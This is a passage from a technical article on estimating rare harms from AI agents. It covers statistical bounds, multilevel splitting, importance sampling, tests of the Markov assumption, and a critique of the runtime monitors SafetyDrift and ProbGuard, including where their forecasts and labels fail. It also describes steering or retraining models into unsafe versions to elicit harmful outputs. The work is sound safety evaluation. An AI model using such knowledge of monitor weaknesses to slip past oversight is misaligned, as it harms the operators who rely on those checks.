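If each run has a chance p of ending in harm, the chance that n independent runs all end safely is (1 - p)^n. If all n runs did end safely and this chance is below 5%, the operator can rule out a risk of p or more with 95% confidence.

To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1% per run, the operator needs n harmless runs, where 0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least 299. If the claim is about runs of 1,000 steps, each test run must also last 1,000 steps, for a total of 299,000. Shorter runs would be enough only if the hazard were the same at every step. If one run ends in harm, the operator needs 473 runs in total to support the same claim, and should choose the number of runs before starting.

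For small risks, the upper limit after n harmless runs is close to 3/n. An operator who wants to keep the risk over a month of 300 tasks to 1% needs a risk of about one in 30,000 per task. Showing this directly would take about 90,000 harmless runs, or 25 years at ten tasks a day.

The runs also have to be independent and typical of the agent's work. Suppose 1% of tasks always lead to harm and the rest never do. If the operator picks ten tasks at random and runs each one 30 times, there is about a 90% chance that all 300 runs are harmless, even though the risk for a new task is 1%.

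A chain can't improve on this limit when the runs are complete. After K(y) harmless visits to a state, the upper limit on its chance of harm is about 3/K(y) per visit. Multiplying this by the average number of visits per run, K(y)/n, gives 3/n for each state. The limits for all the states therefore add up to more than the direct limit. After 200 harmless runs of the customer-service agent, the total would be 3%, compared with a direct limit of 1.5%.

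### Multilevel splitting

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that events nobody saw during development can become prominent once a model is widely used. An operator can measure the risk of such events by designing tests in which harm is more common and then correcting for the difference.

Multilevel splitting divides the path to harm into stages that are each fairly common. Suppose the customer-service agent can leak data only by opening a private record, then drafting a message that contains it, and sending the message to an outsider. It has a 10% chance of opening such a record, a 5% chance of then drafting the message, and a 2% chance of then sending it. The chance of a leak is therefore one in 10,000 per run, but the operator doesn't know this.

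The operator starts 1,000 runs and saves a copy of each one at the moment it opens a private record, which happens in about 100 of them. The operator then starts 1,000 new runs from randomly chosen copies. About 50 of these reach the drafting stage, and the operator saves them too. Another 1,000 runs from there produce about 20 leaks. The estimated risk is

100/1,000 × 50/1,000 × 20/1,000 = 1/10,000

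If the saved copies at each stage are about equally dangerous, the standard error is about 28% of the estimate. Ordinary testing would need about 130,000 runs to be as accurate, and 3,000 ordinary runs would have a 74% chance of producing no leaks.

Multiplying the three fractions relies only on the chain rule of probability. Each new run starts from a saved copy that includes everything that happened up to that point, so the method doesn't need the Markov assumption. A fitted chain would assume that all runs with a draft waiting had the same chance of causing harm.

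*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes three things that splitting requires of a simulator: a score for how far a run has progressed towards the event, a checkpoint of everything needed to restart the run, and new randomness that doesn't depend on the past. For an agent, the checkpoint has to include files, databases, unsent messages, simulated customers and the clock, as well as the agent's context and memory. Real customers and outside companies' servers can't be returned to an earlier state, so the test has to simulate them. The model also has to choose its outputs at random, because if it always picks the most likely one and the environment responds in the same way each time, every run from the same checkpoint will be identical.

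The score is often the hardest part. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) notes that the ideal score is the chance that the event will eventually happen, given everything so far. For an agent, this is the hitting probability based on the full history instead of a short list of states. It satisfies the same kind of first-step equations, but they can't be solved for a language model because there are far too many possible continuations. Even a small model like GPT-2 has about 10^47 possible outputs of just ten tokens (the pieces of text a model produces one at a time).

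The h from a fitted chain could serve as a rough score for splitting. If the chain is wrong, splitting becomes less efficient, but its estimate is still correct on average, though a single estimate can be far too low. For example, if the agent could also leak data through a shared calendar, a test that scored runs by their drafts would rarely find such a leak.

*SCARCE* (2026) estimates how often a chatbot breaks its safety policy when a given fraction of its users are hostile. It learns a score from data because there is no natural measure of how close a conversation is to a violation.

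The result also depends on the distribution the test samples from. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used splitting to estimate how often random inputs would make small language models produce a particular token, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. It sampled the models' internal activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, because methods that searched for inputs directly often found none that produced the token and so estimated its probability as zero. Splitting is accurate for the fitted distribution, but any mismatch with the real activations biases the result. Tests with simulated customers have the same problem if real customers behave differently.

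### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests an altered agent that is more likely to cause harm, and then gives each harmful run a weight to correct for the alteration. The weight is the probability of that run under the original agent divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the original agent has a 4% chance of writing to the wrong address and then a 0.1% chance of sending the message without noticing. The risk is one in 25,000. The operator alters the agent so that these chances become 40% and 10%. About 40 of 1,000 test runs then end in harm, and each has a weight of

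(0.04/0.40) × (0.001/0.10) = 0.001

The estimate is 40 × 0.001/1,000, or one in 25,000. The operator would need a million ordinary runs to see as many harmful ones.

This method can mislead when the altered agent rarely takes some other path to harm. Suppose the original agent also has a one in 25,000 chance of deleting a customer's only record, but the alteration reduces this to one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing the deletion, in which case the estimate will be only half the true risk. If the deletion does occur, it has a weight of 4, and the estimate is about 50 times too high. The errors average out over many tests, but an operator who runs one test will probably get an answer that is too low and see no sign of a problem.

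Long runs make the weights harder to control because the ratios at each step multiply. If the original agent is 5% more likely than the altered one to make each of 100 choices, the weight is about 131. Yang and colleagues explain that the altered model should therefore make every path to the event more likely by about the same factor.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to chatbots' answers to harmful requests. The researchers made unsafe versions of the models by adding a vector to their internal activations. The weights are valid only if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can, so they sometimes mixed in the original model's probabilities or switched back to the original partway through an answer. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and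 could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Their results also show that a few harmless answers can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when it always chose the most likely next token. Sampling 10,000 answers to each request produced at least one harmful answer for 74% of the requests. Harmless changes in wording could also shift the chance of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one version of a task may not apply to another.

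Yang and colleagues went further by retraining the model's weights to make the event more likely, while penalizing large departures from the original. They tested events as rare as one in a billion, for which ordinary sampling would need about 10^11 runs to reach a standard error of 10%. When the event was a single token appearing with a probability between 10^-9 and 10^-7, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples each on the smaller of their two models, 95% of estimates for the rarest events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The outputs were at most 50 tokens long, far shorter than an agent's run.

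Unlike splitting, importance sampling doesn't require the environment to save and restore runs. But the operator has to know the probability of every output under both models, which rules out most agents that are available only through a company's interface. The environment's probabilities cancel out of the weights, provided it responds to both agents the same way.

### Measuring harm before it happens

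Yang and colleagues needed accurate reference values to check their estimates. To find the chance that a token would ever appear, they ran the original model and added up the probability it gave that token at each step until the token appeared. Averaged over many runs, this sum equals the chance that the token appears, even if no run produces it. This holds however the model depends on history, because each recorded probability already accounts for the whole history.

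An operator can apply the same idea to an agent by recording the model's probability of sending the wrong draft at each step from Error. Suppose the customer-service agent's chance of harm from Error is 0.01% per step instead of 1%. In 1,000 steps from Error, there is a 90% chance that no harm occurs, but the recorded probabilities add up to about 0.1. Dividing that sum by the 200 runs gives a risk of about 0.05% per run.

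This works best when one recognisable action separates the agent from harm, such as sending a draft that already has the wrong address. If the agent could cause harm in many ways, the operator would have to add up the probabilities of all of them, and any omission would make the estimate too low. The method also helps little if the model reasons before it acts, because the reasoning usually determines the action. The recorded probability of the harmful action is then close to 0 or 1, and values close to 1 are as rare as the harm itself.

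*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* measures the probability that a model produces a harmful behaviour in response to each query. It finds that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. Extending this trend made it possible to forecast risks for up to about a thousand times as many queries as were tested.

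## Testing whether the Markov assumption holds

A chain fitted to complete runs reproduces the harm rate in the logs even if the agent isn't Markov. Its other estimates, such as the risk after an error or over a longer horizon, can be badly wrong if the Markov assumption fails.

### Why the assumption concerns the small chain

Any agent is Markov if its state includes the whole history of the run and everything in the environment, because the state then omits nothing about the past. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a language model on its own. If the model chooses among T tokens and can read at most K at once, its states are the sequences of up to K tokens, of which there are about T^K. With two tokens and room for three, there are 14 states. For GPT-3, the chain has about 10^9632 possible transitions, while the training text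 had only 5 × 10^11 tokens.

Such a chain is useless for estimating risk from logs. Until the model's window is full, every new token makes the sequence longer, so the model can't return to an earlier state, nor can an agent whose state is its full history. Almost every state occurs only once, in one run, so there are almost no repeated moves to count.

Leaving out unlikely sequences doesn't help enough. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) points out that grammar and meaning rule out most sequences, but the number left still grows exponentially with length. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) keep only the most likely tokens at each step and send the remaining probability to a separate end state. Keeping three tokens per step gives 59,049 outputs of ten tokens. If those three tokens cover 90% of the probability at each step, the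 outputs together cover only 35%.

Testing the Markov assumption means checking whether a small set of states, such as Normal and Error, retains enough information about the past to predict the next state. These few states merge an enormous number of histories, and *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that merging states typically destroys the Markov property.

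### Merging different situations

Suppose the operator of the customer-service agent can't tell when a run contains an error, so they merge Normal and Error into one state, Working. An average run spends 42.5 steps in Working before it ends, and 5% of runs end in harm. The fitted chance of harm at each step is therefore 0.05/42.5, or about 0.12%. In the merged chain, the eventual risk from the start is still 5%.

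But the merged chain's forecast stays at 5% until the run ends, whereas the original chain's rises to 7.5% after an error. Merging distorts short-term forecasts more. The merged chain gives every run a 1.1% chance of harm within ten steps, when the true figure is 0.8% from Normal and 3.6% from Error. An operator who relied on the merged chain and planned to intervene whenever the ten-step risk passed 2% would never intervene.

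Merging states in this way is called lumping. Kemeny and Snell proved exactly when the merged process is still a Markov chain, and *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates their theorem. For any two merged states A and B, every original state in A must have the same total probability of moving into B. In Kemeny and Snell's example, the weather in the Land of Oz is nice, rainy or snowy. Rain and snow each have a one in four chance of being followed by nice weather the next day, so we can merge them into "bad weather" and still have a Markov chain.

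Normal and Error fail this condition because a step from Normal has a 2% chance of leading to Done and no chance of leading to Harm, while a step from Error has a 4% chance of leading to Done and a 1% chance of leading to Harm. If the operator had recorded wrong edits and wrong addresses as separate states, merging them could be harmless, provided both had the same chance of returning to Normal, of ending safely and of causing harm. How often one kind of error turned into the other wouldn't matter.

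If the condition fails, the merged process is non-Markov for some starting mixes of states, as *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) explains, but not necessarily for all. If the customer-service agent's runs started in the settled mix of 87% Normal and 13% Error, the same share of the remaining runs would end in harm at every step, and Working would be a valid state. But runs actually start in Normal. Their hazard is zero at the first step and climbs to about 0.13%, so the risk depends on how many steps a run has already taken.

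### Mixed tasks

A chain also lumps situations together when it uses one table for different types of task. Suppose 90% of an agent's tasks have a hazard of 0.0001 per step and the other 10% have a hazard of 0.01. Over 1,000 steps, about 9.5% of the safer tasks and nearly all of the riskier ones end in harm, so the total risk is

1 - (0.9 × 0.9999^1000 + 0.1 × 0.99^1000) = 19%

The average hazard is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109. Putting this into the independent-steps formula gives 66%. An operator who tested each task for only ten steps would measure a hazard close to this average and make the same mistake.

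The formula goes wrong because the riskier runs soon drop out:

| Steps taken | Riskier tasks among runs still going | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.00109 |
| 100 | 3.9% | 0.00049 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.00025 |
| 500 | 0.08% | 0.00011 |

No task gets safer as it goes on. To see why the average must fall, let m be the average hazard among the runs still going and V the variance of their hazards. A run with hazard p survives the next step with probability 1 - p, so the average among the survivors is

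average of p(1 - p) / average of (1 - p) = (m - m^2 - V)/(1 - m) = m - V/(1 - m)

The average therefore falls at every step unless all the hazards are equal. Vaupel and Yashin (1985) describe the same effect in groups of people, animals and machines in *Heterogeneity's ruses*, and warn that assuming a group's overall pattern holds for its members can lead to bad policy. An operator who saw the pooled hazard fall might conclude that long runs were safe and remove the step limit, which would be a mistake for the riskier tasks.

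Longer tests reduce the error at the tested length but not at others. An operator who fits a single hazard to complete runs of 1,000 steps gets 0.00021 per step, which gives the correct failure risk of 19% for 1,000 steps. The same hazard gives 2% for the first 100 steps, when the true risk is 7%, and 88% for 10,000 steps, when the true risk is 67%.

### A hazard that rises with time

The hazard may also rise during a run, for instance because the agent's notes fill up with mistakes. Suppose the hazard at step t is 0.00001 × t. An operator who tests the agent for 50 steps will find an average hazard of 0.000255. Extrapolating this to 1,000 steps gives

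1 - (1 - 0.000255)^1000 = 23%

By step 1,000, however, the hazard is 0.01 and the hazards up to that point sum to about 5, so the true risk of failure by then is over 99%.

A short test overstates the long-run risk when tasks have different hazards, and understates it when the hazard rises as a task runs. These effects can cancel out, which hides both of them. Vaupel and Yashin, in *The Deviant Dynamics*, show that death rates rise faster for individuals than for the group they belong to. For example, suppose that tasks' starting hazards are exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.001, and that each task's hazard then grows by 0.1% per step. The average hazard among the remaining runs stays almost exactly constant, although every task is 2.7 times as dangerous after 1,000 steps as at the start. A constant hazard would seem to fit the logs and would give the right total risk for the same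 mix of tasks, but it would badly understate how much an operator could gain by restarting a long task.

### Shared causes

Separate runs of the same agent can fail together because they share a model, instructions and outside services. Suppose an operator runs 14 copies of the customer-service agent each day. On 5% of days, an outside service returns wrong addresses, and each run then has a 62% chance of ending in harm. On other days the chance is 2%. The average risk per run is still 5%.

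| Harmful runs in one day | If runs are independent | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 51% | 28% |
| At least five | 0.04% | 4.9% |

The shared cause makes harmful days rarer but much worse. An operator who planned for independent failures would expect a day with five or more harmful runs about once every six years, but such days would actually occur about once every 20 days.

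*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves the general result for repeated trials of an agent. If each run has risk p under the shared conditions, and the runs are otherwise independent, the chance that all k runs are safe is the average of (1 - p)^k over those conditions. This function is convex (it curves upwards), so its average is at least as large as its value at the average p. Compared with independent runs at the same average risk, a shared cause can therefore only lower the chance of at least one failure, but it raises the chance that every run fails.

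Shared causes also make logs less informative than the same number of independent runs. If the operator collects 1,400 runs over 100 days and treats them as independent, they will calculate a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points for the estimated risk. The true standard error in this example is 1.4 points, so the logs provide about as much information as 250 independent runs.

The operator can look for shared causes by counting days without harm. If the runs were independent, 49% of days would have none, but here 72% do. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes an equivalent check for groups of trials in which every run succeeds.

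### Testing for memory

The usual test for memory checks whether the previous state helps predict the next one when the current state is known. It compares an ordinary, first-order chain with a second-order chain, which has a separate set of probabilities for each pair of previous and current states. Anderson and Goodman developed the classical tests for this comparison in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains* (1957).

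In the customer-service agent's logs, 4% of the 7,500 steps from Normal led to Error. Of those steps, 250 came immediately after a repair. If the previous state doesn't matter, about 10 of the 250 should lead to another error. Suppose 20 do. Allowing a separate error rate after a repair then raises twice the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the logs under the model) by 8.5. If the previous state didn't matter, an increase at least this large would occur about 0.4% of the time.

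TraceToChain uses the Akaike information criterion, which adds a penalty of 2 for each additional probability. Here the improvement of 8.5 exceeds the penalty of 2, so the chain with memory scores better. When rare moves make the usual approximations unreliable, *Exact test for Markov order* (2013) offers an alternative. It generates artificial sequences that match the observed ones in every first-order count, then checks whether the real logs show more memory than the artificial ones.

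An order test adds only one more step of history. If a repair raised the error rate for the rest of the run, most of the affected steps would come after another step in Normal, and the test would group them with unaffected steps. Sorting steps by a longer summary of the past, such as the number of earlier errors, can help detect this effect. Schmeller, Erdmann and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,022 patients with heart failure in *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events*. Each previous hospital stay was associated with a 24% higher rate of further admissions, which clearly violates the Markov assumption for a model with only the states home, hospital and death.

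An agent's earlier errors may cause later ones, or some runs may simply be more error-prone throughout. The small Markov chain is wrong in either case, but repairing errors faster would help much more if errors cause further errors.

*A hybrid landmark Aalen-Johansen estimator for transition probabilities* describes a way to test one type of move at a time. We could take the runs that are in Normal at step 20, split them by whether they were in Normal or Error at step 10, and compare how often each group makes a new error. If only one type of move depends on the past, the operator can treat it separately and still pool the data for the others.

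Another common check is to square the transition matrix and compare the result with the observed two-step moves. For the customer-service agent, a run in Normal should be in Error two steps later 6.56% of the time. A clear mismatch means the chain is wrong. A match is weaker evidence, because a process with memory can also pass. *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* (2024) points out that this check isn't equivalent to testing the Markov assumption.

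### Why one test is not enough

TraceToChain accepts a fitted chain only if it passes both its order test and a timing test. The timing test compares the steps at which successful runs finished with the chain's predictions, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

A simulation in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* shows why both the timing test and the order test are needed. On 15 sets of runs generated by second-order chains, the timing test rejected none and the order test rejected all 15. The timing test uses only one number from each successful run, and a chain of the wrong order can still predict that number well. The combined rule also correctly accepted all 30 sets generated by first-order chains.

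The memory in this simulation was very strong. The Akaike criterion favoured the second-order chain by at least 1,310 points, although any margin above zero would have led to a rejection. The result therefore doesn't show how often the order test would detect weaker memory.

The order test can also miss violations of the Markov assumption that a timing test detects. In the example with mixed tasks, every step before harm has the same label, Working, so the previous label adds no information and the order test can't reject the chain. But 39% of the harm within 1,000 steps occurs in the first 100, whereas a single fitted hazard predicts 11%. A few dozen harmful runs would usually be enough to show the difference. TraceToChain's timing test would need a small change to detect this, because it uses only the times at which runs succeed.

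Neither test has much power for the moves that matter most. The logs of the customer-service agent contain only ten moves from Error to Harm. Suppose half of the steps from Error come after an earlier repair, and those steps are three times as likely to lead to Harm as the others. The operator would typically see about seven harmful moves in the first group and three in the second. Even if an earlier repair made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 34% of the time. A chain that describes the common moves well can therefore pass every test even if its estimate of harm is wrong.

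### Comparing periods, tasks and longer runs

To test for change over time, the operator can fit separate tables to different periods and check whether they differ by more than chance. The periods can be stages of a run, such as early and late steps, or calendar periods, such as the weeks before and after a software update. A few long periods work best, because each extra period adds another table of probabilities to estimate. *Global and local tests to assess stationarity of Markov transition models* gives the number of additional probabilities as k(k - 1)(T - 1) for k states and T periods, or 1,710 for ten states and 20 periods.

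A difference between early and late steps can also come from mixing different types of tasks, so the operator should compare task types too. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a study of 9,374 agent runs in which Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the link between longer runs and failure reversed after they controlled for task difficulty.

Short tests are an inefficient way to detect a rising hazard. If the hazard at step t were 0.00001 × t, 1,000 runs of 50 steps would produce about three harmful runs in the first 25 steps and nine in the last 25. A constant hazard would produce a split at least this uneven in the same direction about 7% of the time, so nearly 50,000 steps of testing would not give strong evidence that the hazard rises.

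A better test is to fit the chain to short runs and check its forecast on longer ones. In this example, the constant hazard measured over 50 steps predicts that 5% of runs will cause harm within 200 steps, but the true figure is 18%. A hundred runs of 200 steps would produce about 18 harmful runs instead of the predicted five. This test uses less than half as many steps and leaves little doubt that the chain is wrong.

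The longer runs should be new ones with the same mix of tasks. If only the hardest tasks take 200 steps, the comparison will mix the effect of difficulty with the effect of time. A chain that passes at 200 steps could still fail at 1,000, for example if the agent's memory fills up at step 500.

### What to do when a chain fails

If task types differ, the simplest solution is to give each type its own table. In the example above, separate hazards of 0.0001 and 0.01 give the correct 19%. But each table then has less data, and the operator has to know the future mix of tasks. If the share of riskier tasks rose from 10% to 20%, the risk over 1,000 steps would rise to 28%.

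If the agent's earlier states affect its next step, the operator can add them to the current state. A second-order chain becomes an ordinary chain if each state is a pair of successive states. The customer-service agent would then have at most four transient states, but an agent with 160 transient states could have 25,600. Going back further multiplies the number again but may sometimes be necessary, since *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) finds that the last turn of a conversation affects a language model most, but the two before it also matter.

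Adding a count of past errors to the state is often simpler. If the operator distinguishes no errors, one, and two or more, the chain can represent an agent that becomes less reliable after each error. Schmeller and colleagues used a similar model for hospital stays, but too few patients had enough stays for them to estimate the later transitions well.

No amount of recorded history will make the process Markov if the next step depends on something the logs never show directly. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) suggests adding one earlier observation at a time to the state until a test no longer rejects the Markov assumption. If the test still rejects it after many additions, the paper recommends a model with a hidden state. The test uses the current observation to predict both later and earlier ones, then checks whether the errors in the two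 predictions are related, which they aren't in a Markov process. It assumes that the overall distribution of states stays constant, which isn't true of runs that start in Normal and then end.

A semi-Markov model lets the chance of leaving a state depend on how long the agent has been there. Suppose the customer-service agent either repairs an error within ten steps or never does. From the eleventh step on, an agent still in Error can only move to Done, with a 4% chance per step, or to Harm, with a 1% chance, so its run has a 20% chance of ending in harm. *Investigation of multiple nosocomial infections using a semi-Markov multi-state model* uses this kind of model for infections caught in hospital because some moves between states failed a test of the Markov assumption.

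We can still use the first-step equations to find a semi-Markov agent's eventual risk of failure when it enters a state, because that risk depends only on which state comes next. Calculating the risk of failure within a fixed number of steps is harder because it requires the whole distribution of times spent in each state, including long stays, which are rare in the logs.

A hidden Markov model assumes that an unseen state follows its own Markov chain and affects what we observe. For an agent, the hidden state could represent a false belief that makes errors more likely until the agent corrects it. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, applied such a model to language models that answer many questions in one session. They chose the number of hidden states by fitting models with different numbers to the first 70% of the answers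 and comparing the probabilities these models gave to the rest.

The evidence for additional hidden states can be weak. On Claude's answers to reasoning questions, a model with three hidden states gave the remaining results only about 1.24 times the probability that a one-state model did. The researchers chose three states and rejected a fourth because it barely improved the fit and increased the computation by 78%.

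In simulated data where a persistent hidden state affected the results, the hidden Markov model's estimate of reliability was off by 0.0006, compared with 0.0075 for a model that assumed independence. The hidden Markov model's 95% interval was much wider, at 0.16 instead of 0.02. When the simulated results were independent, its error was 0.022, compared with 0.008 for the simpler model, and its interval was still 0.15 wide. A wide interval from a hidden Markov model is therefore not evidence that the results depend on one another.

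This model would not solve the problem of a rising hazard, because it assumes that the hidden state follows the same table throughout the session. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that the table could vary over time, but that would mean estimating many more probabilities. Adding bands of elapsed time to the states is simpler, but the logs have no data on steps beyond the longest run.

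## Two published systems that predict unsafe behaviour, re-examined

An operator can use a fitted chain during a run as well as before it. At each step, a monitor looks up the risk from the agent's current state and intervenes if it is too high. SafetyDrift and ProbGuard, two monitors published in 2026, work this way, and their papers include enough numbers to check several of their claims.

### How SafetyDrift works

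Dhodapkar and Pishori gave 40 tasks to Claude Sonnet in a simulated environment, ten each in data handling, system administration, debugging, and research and communication. They recorded 357 runs, which lasted 8.3 steps on average and 25 at most. At each step, fixed rules turn the measures of data, tools and reversibility into one of five risk levels: Safe, Mild, Elevated, Critical or Violated. For example, an agent that has read credentials is at Elevated and moves to Critical if it also runs code. An agent reaches Violated when it does something irreversible after reading sensitive data and using the network.

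The monitor has a separate transition table for each type of task. It flags a run when the chance of a violation within the next few steps passes a threshold. In a test on 72 runs not used for fitting, it flagged 94.7% of the runs with a violation, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each action separately flagged 52.6% of the runs with a violation and 38.2% of the safe runs. Showing it the last three actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which contains 1,000 sequences of actions that look harmless at first, also finds that language models have difficulty detecting risk early.

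### Why every run seems to end in a violation

The paper also gives a table for all types of task together:

| Present level | Next: Safe | Next: Mild | Next: Elevated | Next: Critical | Next: Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

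This chain reaches Violated with probability 1 from every level because it has no safe ending. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute this to the data and tool flags never falling, but a violation would be certain even if the flags could fall. Only 186 of the 357 recorded runs (52%) had a violation.

To see how much a safe ending matters, suppose every step before a violation also had a 6% chance of ending the run safely, with the other probabilities scaled down so that the total stays at 100%. The eventual risk is then 51% from Safe, 61% from Mild, and 52% from Elevated or Critical. The 6% is invented, and was chosen to bring the risk from Safe close to the observed 52%.

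The paper acknowledges that real agents finish their tasks and stop, and it bases the monitor on short horizons for this reason. But the chain doesn't allow for runs finishing, and this affects short forecasts too, because a typical run lasts only about eight steps and may well finish within the next five. Over 25 steps, the length of the longest run, the table gives a risk of 85% starting from Safe.

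### Why Mild looks riskier than Critical

In the table, a run at Critical has a 7% chance of a violation at each step, so its risk over five steps is 1 - 0.93^5, or 30%. For a run at Mild, the same calculation gives 45%. The paper's figures, calculated from unrounded probabilities, are 29.5% and 46.3%. An operator who used this table would pay more attention to an agent at Mild than to one at Critical.

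Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that the reversal comes mainly from mixing task types. In communication tasks, the five-step risk is 85.1% from Mild and 96.9% from Elevated. In debugging and system administration, it is below 5% from every level. Runs at Mild come disproportionately from communication tasks, while runs at Critical come from all types.

As an invented example, suppose the risk in communication tasks is 85% from Mild and 97% from Critical, while in technical tasks it is 2% and 4%. Critical is riskier in both types of task. But if communication tasks make up half of the steps at Mild and only a quarter of those at Critical, the average risk is 44% from Mild and 27% from Critical. The monitor's separate tables avoid this problem.

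### A simpler rule does about as well

The type of task alone predicts most of the violations:

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging | 67 | 2 |

Flagging every communication and data-handling run before it starts, regardless of what the agent does, would catch 180 of the 186 runs with a violation (96.8%) and falsely flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). SafetyDrift's corresponding rates were 94.7% and 11.8%.

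The comparison isn't exact, because the rule's scores are calculated from the table of all 357 runs, while SafetyDrift's come from its 72 test runs. In those runs, SafetyDrift caught 36 of 38 violations and raised four false alarms in 34 safe runs. But the test set was about a fifth of the full data and had the same mix of task types and outcomes. It would therefore include about 36 communication and data-handling runs with a violation and four without, so the rule would probably have scored exactly the same as SafetyDrift.

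The published risks suggest that this is because a monitor with a threshold of 50% would do almost the same thing as flagging runs by type. In data handling, the five-step risk is between 56% and 67% from every level, so the monitor would flag every run. It would flag no technical runs, and it would flag any communication run that reached Mild.

An operator can use SafetyDrift, but not the simple rule, to decide when to intervene during a run. To find out how useful SafetyDrift's timing is, we would need to compare it with another simple rule, such as pausing a communication run when the agent first opens sensitive data.

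Even the type of task may be less informative than the specific task. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran each data-handling task ten times, so 80 violations in 100 runs could mean that eight tasks always led to a violation and two never did. They also split the data into training and test sets by run rather than by task, so the monitor was probably trained on other runs of the tasks it was tested on. The results therefore don't show how well it would do on a new task.

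### Memory and labels

A chi-squared test rejected the first-order Markov assumption behind SafetyDrift's chain (p < 0.001). Using the previous level as well as the current one to predict the next level raised accuracy from 75.3% to 81.6%, and adding the level before that raised it to 83.6%.

Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the first-order model because a second-order monitor caught exactly the same share of violations and raised the same share of false alarms. The equal scores are weak evidence that the agent's history doesn't matter, because extra memory can't change the scores much if the type of task decides nearly every flag.

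Accuracy at predicting the next level is also a poor guide to how well a model predicts violations. In the pooled table, staying put is the most likely outcome at every level, so choosing the most likely next level always means predicting no change. Removing the data measure from the state raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, even though a violation can't be defined without that measure.

A larger problem is that the labels depend on which tools the agent used, regardless of what it wrote. If an agent reads customers' complaints, removes the personal details and emails a summary, the run can still count as a violation. The paper acknowledges that this may inflate the rate for communication tasks. Since those tasks involve sending things to people, the 100% rate may partly reflect what the tasks required. In 19 further runs with Claude Haiku, a smaller model, the rate for communication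 tasks was again 100%, which would be unsurprising if the labels mostly recorded the tools a task needed.

### How ProbGuard works

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues illustrate ProbGuard's yes/no questions with a household robot that mustn't leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The questions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. The unsafe state is the one where the answers are yes, no and yes, in that order.

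The developers fit a chain to logged runs, usually with Laplace smoothing, which here adds 1 only to the counts of moves that the expert considers possible. During a run, ProbGuard looks up the chance that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards, and intervenes if this is below a threshold. It can halt the run, or let the agent continue with a warning added to its prompt.

### The driving experiment

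The first experiment used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The researchers fitted a chain to 30 simulated runs of each scenario. In the seven scenarios where the car broke a traffic law or crashed, they measured how long before the violation the first warning came. They also tested for false alarms on safe runs from six other scenarios.

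| Threshold | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False alarms in safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.2 s | 15.8 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.3 s | 23.0 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.8 s | 38.7 s | 100% |

The paper's abstract reports the longest warning, 38.66 seconds, but omits that the threshold used to get it also flagged every safe run. At the threshold with no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. In one of these, the law gave the car 20 seconds to stop in a traffic jam, and the warning came 0.77 seconds before the time ran out.

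The absence of false alarms at 0.3 is encouraging but is based on only six scenarios. If we treat each scenario as one observation, a true false-alarm rate of 39% would still have a 5% chance of producing none.

We can also use the false alarms to check the forecasts. If the forecasts are correct, at least half of the runs whose predicted risk ever passes 50% must end in a violation. The predicted risk passed 50% in 75% of safe runs, so the forecasts were too high unless at least 43% of all runs in the same conditions would end in a violation.

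Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also compare ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close the car is to breaking a rule. ProbGuard at 0.3 warned earlier than REDriver's strictest setting in two scenarios, later in three, and at the same time in two. Its apparent advantage is much larger at 0.7, where it flags every safe run and so naturally warns early.

### The household experiment and its cost

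In the second experiment, GPT-4o-mini controlled a simulated household robot. For each task, the researchers again logged 30 runs and fitted a separate chain to them. They set the model to always choose the most likely token, so the 30 runs of a task may have been very similar.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Completed tasks lost per unsafe run avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
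| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | |
| Halt, 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 0.9 |
| Halt, 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 0.9 |
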